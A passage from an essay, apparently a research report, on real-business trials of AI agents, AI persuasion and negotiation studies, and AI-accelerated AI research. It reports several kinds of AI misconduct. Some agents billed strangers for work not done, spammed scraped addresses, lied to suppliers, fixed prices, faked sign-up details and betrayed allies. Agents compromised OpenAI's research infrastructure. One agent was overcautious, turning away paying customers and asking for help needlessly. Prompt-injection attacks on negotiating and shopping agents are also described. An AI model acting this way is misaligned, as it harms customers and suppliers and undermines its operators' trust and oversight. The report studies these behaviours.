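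After two weeks, PYMNTS ran a positive headline about the café, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Curious visitors increase sales, but a café with 80 customers a day can still lose money on wages, rent and supplies. The café's profit, which a screen on its wall shows in real time, is a more useful figure than the number of visitors.

### Three days to make a profit

Andon Market and the café are one shop each, so their results depend heavily on location and luck. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models started five real businesses each. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, email and a browser, and agents could create other agents to help. The rules required the agents to invent a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot, deliver it within 24 hours and offer easy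 refunds (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). They couldn't contact strangers to make sales. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and traded for 77 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' test lost money. The lab ranks models by profit, so GPT-6.2 Astra came first by losing the least, though it sold nothing. An agent that left its $1,000 untouched would have beaten it. Astra asked for human help 21 times, wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and spent only $65 per business on advertising. It interpreted the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away customers who were willing to pay. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs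 thinks pessimism, more than data, led Astra to conclude that doing nothing would be most profitable.

Claude Fable 5.2 found customers, selling $316 of energy-code reports to builders and $338 of same-day funeral programmes. Its five businesses together took in $698 but spent about $1,700, much of it on advertising. All 12 sales in the experiment came through Google adverts. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, against roughly 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same spending and average order, it would have taken in about $1,640 and nearly broken even. That rate may be too high a benchmark for a three-day-old website with no reviews.

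A few orders can also change results this small. The business that sold energy-code reports made four sales and lost $134. Two more sales at the same price, without further costs, would have made it profitable.

These losses leave out the cost of running the AI, which could exceed all the other costs. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial in September, in which seven agents each had $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They made nothing. Their real transactions came to about $360, while running the models cost $2,800, or $400 per agent. Adding $400 to each business's losses in Andon Labs' trial would more than double even Gemini's.

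The agents in the September trial also behaved much worse. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it began billing strangers for work it hadn't done. The invoices came to $12,431, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled them. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an internet forum and sent them unwanted messages. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours without a break. The ban on contacting strangers in Andon Labs' trial probably helped prevent similar trouble there, though the models were also different.

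### What the simulation leaves out

GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 in the simulation, but its successor made no sales in the real trial. Fable 5.2, which ranked 12th in the simulation, made 11 of the trial's 12 sales. The trial gave each model only five businesses and lasted three days instead of a year, so we shouldn't put much weight on the reversed order, though the difference in the amount of money is harder to dismiss.

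One likely reason is that Vending-Bench 2 supplies the customers. The machine already stands on a street where people want drinks and snacks, and a formula determines how many they buy at each price. An agent that buys cheaply and sets sensible prices will do well. In the real trials, the agents also had to think of something people wanted, reach those people and persuade them to trust an unknown website. Backlund similarly says that Luna knows how to buy stock, set reasonable prices and find staff, but that making a profit may need "something more strategic".

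The simulation includes late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, which Andon Labs added after seeing what happened to its real machines. But designers can add only the problems that someone has thought of, and it is hard to imagine anyone including the 120 eggs. Mona had staff to stop it, whereas a simulation with no rule about stoves would have added the eggs to stock.

### Which failures have faded?

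Giving in to customers did the most damage in 2025. Later reports include few cases of this, and in the simulation some newer models are now too strict with customers. Opus 5.5 refuses customers' refunds, and Grok 4.7 refuses most of them. But ordinary shoppers rarely try to trick Luna as the Journal's reporters tricked Claudius, and a customer of a new website can't apply much pressure in 77 hours. The newer systems might still give in to people who try as hard as those reporters did.

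Models have improved at keeping track of commitments more clearly in the simulation, where the best ones now stay coherent for a whole simulated year. In real businesses, Luna forgot an attendance policy and Mona forgot holiday requests, so the problem persisted at least with models from early 2026. The simulation mostly generates orders, prices and stock levels, which are easy to record in notes. An employee's holiday is easier to overlook because nothing happens until the day she is absent. Andon Labs hasn't reported a long trial of a real shop with one of the newest models, so this weakness may already be smaller than these examples suggest.

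Claudius seems to have invented its payment account by mistake, but several newer models lie to suppliers on purpose. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. In another, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

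More capable models aren't consistently more or less honest. GPT-6 Astra never lied in the simulation and has the highest score, so a model can do well there without lying. GPT-6 Sol, from the same company, lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for. Opus 5 joined or proposed price-fixing in all six of its games against other models, while Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and always refused. In the December trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable 5.2 refused to do.

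This kind of dishonesty may hurt a business more in real trade than in the simulation, where suppliers don't talk to each other. A real wholesaler that cut its price because of a false quote might learn from the old distributor that the quote was false, and could then refuse to deal with the shop again.

AI systems' poor business strategy has improved less than their other weaknesses. Claudius ignored a $100 offer, Luna filled a shop in an expensive district with things few people came to buy, and none of the 15 businesses in December found an idea that earned back its advertising costs. The newest models have also become too cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra would have managed someone else's money safely, but its businesses had almost no chance of making a profit.

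### Compared with what?

Andon Labs says that current models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The first claim fits every real trial since Project Vend's better weeks, and even in those weeks the model relied on people to restock the fridge. The second claim is harder to judge because none of the trials included a control group of people running the same business.

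Many human shopkeepers fail too. About 16% of the new American shops mentioned earlier closed within a year, and many of the survivors must have lost money at first. If Andon Market's balance keeps falling by $8,000 a month, its original money will run out around the end of April 2027, roughly a year after it opened. That would put it among the weaker new shops, but we can learn little about a manager from one bad shop. Andon Labs could also keep it open for reasons unrelated to retail. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company.

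Publicity makes the sales figures hard to interpret. Andon Market's website advertises its appearance on the front page of The New York Times, which is publicity that most new gift shops never get. Luna wrote in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that "the novelty brings people in once" and that quality has to bring them back. But some people may stay away because an AI runs the shop, since the founders say that part of the public doesn't think AI belongs there. The publicity probably attracts more customers than the AI puts off, which makes the empty shop in September look worse for Luna.

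People also supply much of what the agents lack. Andon Labs signed the leases, so neither landlord had to trust an AI system. It formally employs the staff at Andon Market and guarantees their pay, which presumably makes it easier to hire people for a strange job. The staff correct mistakes and sometimes ignore instructions. When Luna asks the clerk to check something in the back room, he may stay where he is to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. He told IEEE Spectrum that he almost felt he was running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Andon Labs is right to protect the workers with these arrangements, but they mean that the results come from people and software working together.

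Andon Labs could cheaply run a fairer comparison for the three-day trial by giving 15 people $1,000 each and the same rules, and letting another 15 work with an AI agent. Many of the people would probably also lose money, because a new business has to pay for adverts before anyone has heard of it.

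## How well do AI systems persuade, negotiate and cooperate?

The AI agents that ran shops in 2025 gave in easily to people who wanted discounts. AI systems do much better when they are the ones persuading. In typed conversations with strangers, they now change people's opinions more than champion debaters can. It is less clear whether they can bargain well, hold an alliance together or keep someone's trust for a year, partly because most of the experiments last only a few minutes.

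### Changing opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before and after the chat, which averaged about nine minutes, each person rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

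The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by 11.8 percentage points relative to the control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Among some participants contacted again a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments around real elections, with about 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles. Each person chatted with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before the 2024 US election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters on the other side moved by around 10 points.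 These shifts are larger than researchers typically find for video adverts, and about a third of the effect was still detectable more than a month later.

According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so its success didn't depend on hiding its purpose. But they had also agreed to listen to it, which most voters haven't done.

### Can trained people do better?

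Unlike those two teams, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared AI with human persuaders in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, using a ten-question quiz. (An earlier version listed Philipp Schoenegger as the first author.) Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for 67.5% of the time, and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall.

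Results like these were mixed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people, with an average gap of 0.02 standard deviations. Much of the variation between results seemed to come from the choice of model, the subject and the design of the conversation.

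The human persuaders in such studies are often crowd workers with no training. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much stronger ones for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research each. They also held a tournament among 1,154 crowd workers to find the most persuasive, and hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best persuaders could win £1,000. The table gives each group's effect on opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

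| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best crowd workers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI, without those limits | about 13 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but their results improved so little that the change could have been due to chance. No individual debater or crowd worker had a higher estimated persuasive effect than the AI's average.

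The AI did no better than the coached debaters once it had to write short messages at human speed. Without those limits, it produced nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The AI's choice of what to say was therefore about as good as a champion's, and its lead came from saying more. Chatbots don't normally have these limits, but speech also restricts how much anyone can say, so the lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation.

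Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### More facts, and more false ones

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that Lin and colleagues' models also became less persuasive when they had to argue without facts.

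Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then sent the reply it chose. This added 2.3 points for open models. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

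Tailoring arguments to the individual did much less than many people feared. An earlier debate experiment had suggested it might be powerful. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the debates where one side did better, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). But in Hackenburg and colleagues' much larger experiments, personal information added only 0.4 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

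This reliance on facts made the models less accurate. Overall, 81% of their claims were mostly true. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, the share fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30% of the claims were false.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the Science and Nature studies, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*), "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may make false ones because it runs out of good ones.

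People were also bad at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly the listener suspected lying, so a persuader loses little by being inaccurate over ten minutes.

### Getting people to act

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would do no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. Surveys don't test this, because people give up nothing by moving a slider. A few experiments come close to testing it.

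In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the treatment of pigs. To sign, participants had to leave the survey for another website and enter a name and email address. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

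The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the model combine all the methods, which included helping people plan exactly when they would act and asking for a series of small commitments, raised signing by 23.7 points. The AI mostly increased signing among people who already supported the cause, which is very different from getting people to do something they would rather not do.

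The effect was smaller when acting took more effort. Participants could also click on a screen up to 100 times, raising 3 pence for the cause with each click. The AI conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, or about 7 pence, and the result was no longer significant when one of the petitions was excluded from the analysis.

In their last experiment with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured cash donations. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human persuaders were canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers knew the cause well, but canvassers don't usually work by typing. About four and a half months later,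 neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Donating costs money, but many people are glad to have given, so it's a stretch to say they acted against their interest. The quiz comes closer, because Liu and colleagues had the persuader argue for the wrong answer on about half the questions, and anyone who went along with it lost money. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. That fell to 62.4% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55.1% when Claude did, so Claude lowered accuracy by about twice as much as the human persuaders.

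Those human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers, who wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. So one study used trained persuaders, who asked for a gift of less than £1, and the other used untrained persuaders, who tricked people out of a small bonus. Both results count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is still open for decisions such as whether to sign a bad lease, where people have more to lose and can take a week to ask their friends.

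Claude's advantage also shrank over the quiz, from about 13 percentage points on the first question to roughly 4 by the tenth. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers went along with it less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time compared with 72.6%. They showed no such change towards human persuaders.

### Bargaining

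A negotiator has to reach a deal as well as win the argument, because the other side can walk away. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Each negotiator faced all the others, for about 120,000 negotiations. Some negotiations were over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In others, a landlord and tenant or a recruiter and job candidate bargained over several issues, so both could gain by conceding on the issues they cared about less.

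Friendly negotiators reached more deals but got worse terms in them. They still did better overall when there were several issues to negotiate, because they deadlocked less often. Assertive negotiators got better terms when they reached a deal. Experts on human negotiation would have predicted much of this.

They would not have predicted that the best terms would go to a competitor using prompt injection, which means hiding a command in a message so that the AI reading it obeys. The command made opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. But the competition also counted how opponents rated the experience, and this negotiator's ratings were among the worst 4%, so it did not win overall. The best all-round negotiator made a detailed plan before each negotiation, including its price limits and the other side's likely priorities, and kept the plan hidden. It reached a deal 81% of the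 time.

All of these negotiators ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition couldn't test whether a stronger model gets better terms. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then wrote adverts, haggled and closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without checking with anyone. Afterwards the employees exchanged the actual goods, which included snowboards, books and ping-pong balls.

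Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 or on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus completed about two more deals per person. It sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of that. In one run, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another, Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

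The employees didn't seem to notice. They gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If this also happens in real markets, people with weaker agents could lose a little on every deal without finding out.

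In Project Deal, Anthropic found no significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, after adjusting for the higher asking prices of the people who gave such instructions. This seems to conflict with the competition, where assertive agents got better terms. But Project Deal was small, and it took place among colleagues, some of whom had asked their agents to be nice. The participants also had little reason to cheat, so the results may not show how far a ruthless opponent could push these agents.

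### Tricks that work on agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested agents against dishonest sellers in a simulated market. Agents for up to 100 customers looked for a restaurant or a building contractor among up to 300 businesses, which had their own agents. Each customer's agent had to find a business with the right items and facilities, ask about anything missing from the listing and pay as little as possible. The best agents came close to the ideal result when the search tool gave them the three best matches.

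When the list of businesses grew from three to a hundred, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, choosing it 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. They rarely chose the third. Taking the first offer saves time when the offers are equally good. But when they differ, a restaurant could win these customers by answering faster instead of by cooking better food or charging less. People often shop hastily too, and the study had no human group to compare the agents with.

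Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using false awards, invented customer reviews, warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored the ordinary sales tricks but was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest prompt injection, a fake emergency message claiming that competitors were under investigation. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to fool, and after prompt injection they often sent all their payments to the cheating business. False awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

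The newest of these models are more than a year old, and resistance had clearly improved from GPT-4o to Sonnet 4.5. But Bansal and colleagues tested a fixed set of tricks, whereas the Wall Street Journal's reporters kept trying new ones until one worked on their vending machine. The simulated businesses also couldn't learn from failure. A real cheat could test a thousand versions of an advert against the most popular shopping agent and keep whichever worked.

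### Alliances and betrayal

For years, the best-known test of whether AI could deal with several people at once was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. Players are free to break their promises. In 2022, Meta announced Cicero, which combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

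Cicero's success may have come mostly from tactics rather than the social skill it seemed to show. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen more games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed them, but it was poor at persuading and deceiving them.

Today's language models converse far better than Cicero did, and some of them readily deceive each other. In 2025, the media company Every had general-purpose models play Diplomacy against each other. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it misled its allies. In one game, it gained Claude Opus 4's support by promising a shared draw, which the game didn't allow, and then betrayed it.

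The board game Diplomacy rewards players for betraying an ally at the right moment, and the game then ends. A model that plays it well may be good at judging whom to trust, or only at exploiting opponents that trust too easily. Either way, we can't infer from its results how it would treat a supplier it expected to need next year.

### Longer and less friendly encounters

The AI negotiators in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition had no history with each other and kept no memory of a negotiation after it ended. The design came from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the 1980s, but in those, each pair of computer programs played many rounds, so a program could retaliate if its opponent cheated. Without later rounds, the only penalty for using prompt injection was a bad rating. In a long business relationship, it could also lead to the loss of future contracts.

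The friendly negotiators may have had the opposite problem, because they accepted worse terms in return for goodwill and never met the other side again to benefit from it. If the same parties negotiated repeatedly, friendliness might work better than it did in the competition, or opponents might learn to take advantage of it.

Wary people are also rare in these experiments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. The evidence is mixed on whether people discount an argument merely because an AI wrote it. The people most worth persuading, such as bank loan officers, are often wary for professional reasons and can refuse to chat at all. The debaters' conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study lasted a median of 14 minutes,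 and the researchers doubt that anyone could easily get that much attention outside a paid survey. They also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better against AI than the people they tested.

An AI system's reputation would differ from a person's because all copies of a model would share it. Anyone who learns that one copy of a widely used model lied has a reason to distrust every other copy, including those working for honest firms, whereas a saleswoman's other customers may never hear that she lied to one of them. This could push developers to make their models trustworthy, or push dishonest users to hide which model they are using.

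Coalitions are even harder to study in a short experiment. To get the shopkeepers on a street to resist a rent increase together, someone has to convince each of them that the others will hold out, and keep them convinced for months while the landlord offers each one a private discount. An AI system could talk to all of them every day without getting tired. But the shopkeepers also talk to each other, so it would have to tell them all the same thing.

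## Could AI progress accelerate before AI masters social and economic life?

AI could become an excellent AI researcher while it is still bad at running a shop. Designing a better AI system takes much less diplomacy than keeping shopkeepers united against their landlord. A researcher has an idea, writes some code, runs it and compares the result with the old method's. Many of these experiments finish within hours or days, and a computer can score them. AI has learned fastest on tasks with such quick, automatic feedback.

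A capability takeoff could then begin before AI had much social or commercial skill. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI, and none of this would require dealing with customers or landlords. But the feedback might be too weak to keep progress accelerating, or AI research might depend more than it seems to on scarce equipment, slow results and other people.

### When does progress feed on itself?

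In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought examined what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency, the amount of useful work a system does with a given amount of computing power, would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work. Progress therefore speeds up only if software efficiency more than doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

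Suppose AI researchers take 12 months to double the total amount of research ever done, and this doubling triples software efficiency. The next doubling requires twice as much research, but there are now three times as many AI researchers, so they finish in two-thirds of the time, or 8 months. If efficiency instead rises by only 50%, there are 1.5 times as many researchers to do twice as much work, and the next doubling takes 16 months.

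| Doubling of cumulative research | Efficiency triples each time | Efficiency rises by half each time |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 16 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 21.3 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 28.4 months |
| Total time | 29 months | 78 months |
| Total gain in efficiency | 81-fold | 5-fold |

More generally, if efficiency is proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research, each doubling of R takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. If efficiency triples with each doubling of R, r is about 1.58, and if it rises by half, r is about 0.58.

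With tripling, all the later periods add only two years to the first, however many there are, so the formula gives infinite efficiency after three years. Real software must have some limit, but progress could be extremely fast until it got close to that limit. With an r of 0.58, progress gradually slows, though for the first few years it might still be much faster than anything human researchers had managed.

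Eth and Davidson argued from past progress in software that r could be high enough for research to accelerate. The value of r is hard to estimate, partly because AI companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so we can't easily tell which produced the progress.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter equally, so that research output rises with the square root of each. If the chips are fixed, tripling the number of AI researchers multiplies output by only 1.73. In the example above, the second doubling would then take almost 14 months instead of 8, and progress would slow down. Progress would keep speeding up only if each doubling of research more than quadrupled efficiency.

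That may be too pessimistic, because more efficient software can also make experiments cheaper. If the cost of an experiment fell as fast as the cost of running an AI researcher, the original threshold would still apply. But some ideas work in a small model and fail in a large one, so companies would still have to run some very expensive tests.

Buying more chips would help AI research, but it involves the same difficulties as running a shop. Somebody has to raise the money, find a site, build a data centre, connect it to the grid and deal with suppliers who deliver late. An AI system shouldn't be in charge of this work if it makes mistakes like ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove.

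But people already do this work, so an AI company can keep getting more chips even if its AI can't negotiate purchases. According to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, AI companies' computing power is tripling every year. If computing power has a weight of 45% in research, as one estimate suggests, that growth alone multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year. AI's weak commercial skills would hold research back mainly if research needed chips much faster than human managers and builders could supply them.

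### Choosing what to work on

Like a shopkeeper signing a lease, a research director who commits a large share of the company's chips to a new training method may not see the result for months, and never sees what the chips would have achieved on another project. Colleagues also want the chips, so the director may have to persuade some of them to wait.

AI seems to contribute least to the planning and judgment in AI research. OpenAI sorted its researchers' use of agents by type of task and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Kwa quotes an April document in which Anthropic said its own gains were "concentrated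 in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

Research could become much faster even if human judgment remains a bottleneck. If choosing and supervising projects takes a tenth of research time, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, research becomes ten times as fast. It can't get any faster until AI takes over some of the judgment too.

AI can also make a social step unnecessary without being good at it. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when their experiments broke. Agents now solve many of these problems. Several teams have noticed fewer people coming to their help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them.

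Trust still matters inside an AI company. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Astra's share of the chips in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by 59% the following week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by using the chips for other models. A company that distrusts its best AI may therefore lose some of that AI's help without doing much less research overall.

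### How much does AI speed up research in 2026?

Code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code as in earlier years, but that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Kwa estimated what this means for research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and value depends equally on code and everything else. Eight times as much code then multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. If labour has a weight of 55% in overall progress and computing power has the rest, multiplying labour by 2.5 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. (Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the analysis.)

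This calculation also suggests that the rest of a researcher's job isn't a strict bottleneck. If each project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instantaneous coding could at most have doubled the amount of code, by freeing the half of the researcher's time spent on coding. But some of the extra code may be long-winded or barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include a web tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

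Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are not very reliable. In a METR experiment in 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in its risk report.

Outside estimates in the spring were modest. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic of about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated a speed-up of about 1.55 times for all research labour at Anthropic. It also estimated that making labour four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 1.75 times.

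Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of OpenAI's agent Codex. On 8% of the days they contributed in the second quarter of 2026, they finished work that would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours without AI. A year earlier, the figure was 2%. Language models estimated these times. The estimates are only an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen different work.

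### METR's study of Anthropic

METR tried to measure research progress rather than the work that goes into it. From August to October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities on clearly specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as before.

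The main public evidence is an index that combines Anthropic's results on many tests of AI ability. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more at first.

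The estimate depends on how METR analyses the tests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR has other evidence for its conclusions, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

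Anthropic had been undecided about whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's public report in August said it had not yet reached "a factor of 2". The private version said it was plausible that it had, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

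The acceleration surprised many experts. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that progress looks slower if we count only the models Anthropic has released.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' effective labour by much more. Cotra, who took no part in the study, reasons that some progress comes from using more chips for training each year, so software must improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and chips contribute equally to software research, that requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the required increase may now be about 10 times. By Kwa's formula, 3.5 times as much labour would be enough. Anthropic's staff say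 they get about 12 times as much done, which is closer to Cotra's figure, but the 2025 experiment is a reason to treat such reports with caution.

We can't yet tell from a doubled pace whether r is above 1. When AI first takes over a large share of research, progress should speed up whether r is 1.58 or 0.58. We would see the difference later, in whether the pace kept rising on the same chips. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) within a year. That extrapolation relies heavily on one year of data from one company.

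Most of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it fits well with the idea that research can speed up while social and commercial skills lag behind. In the same autumn that METR was measuring rapid progress at Anthropic, the company's Fable 5.2 model ran five businesses for Andon Labs, and all of them lost money.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and Byrnes

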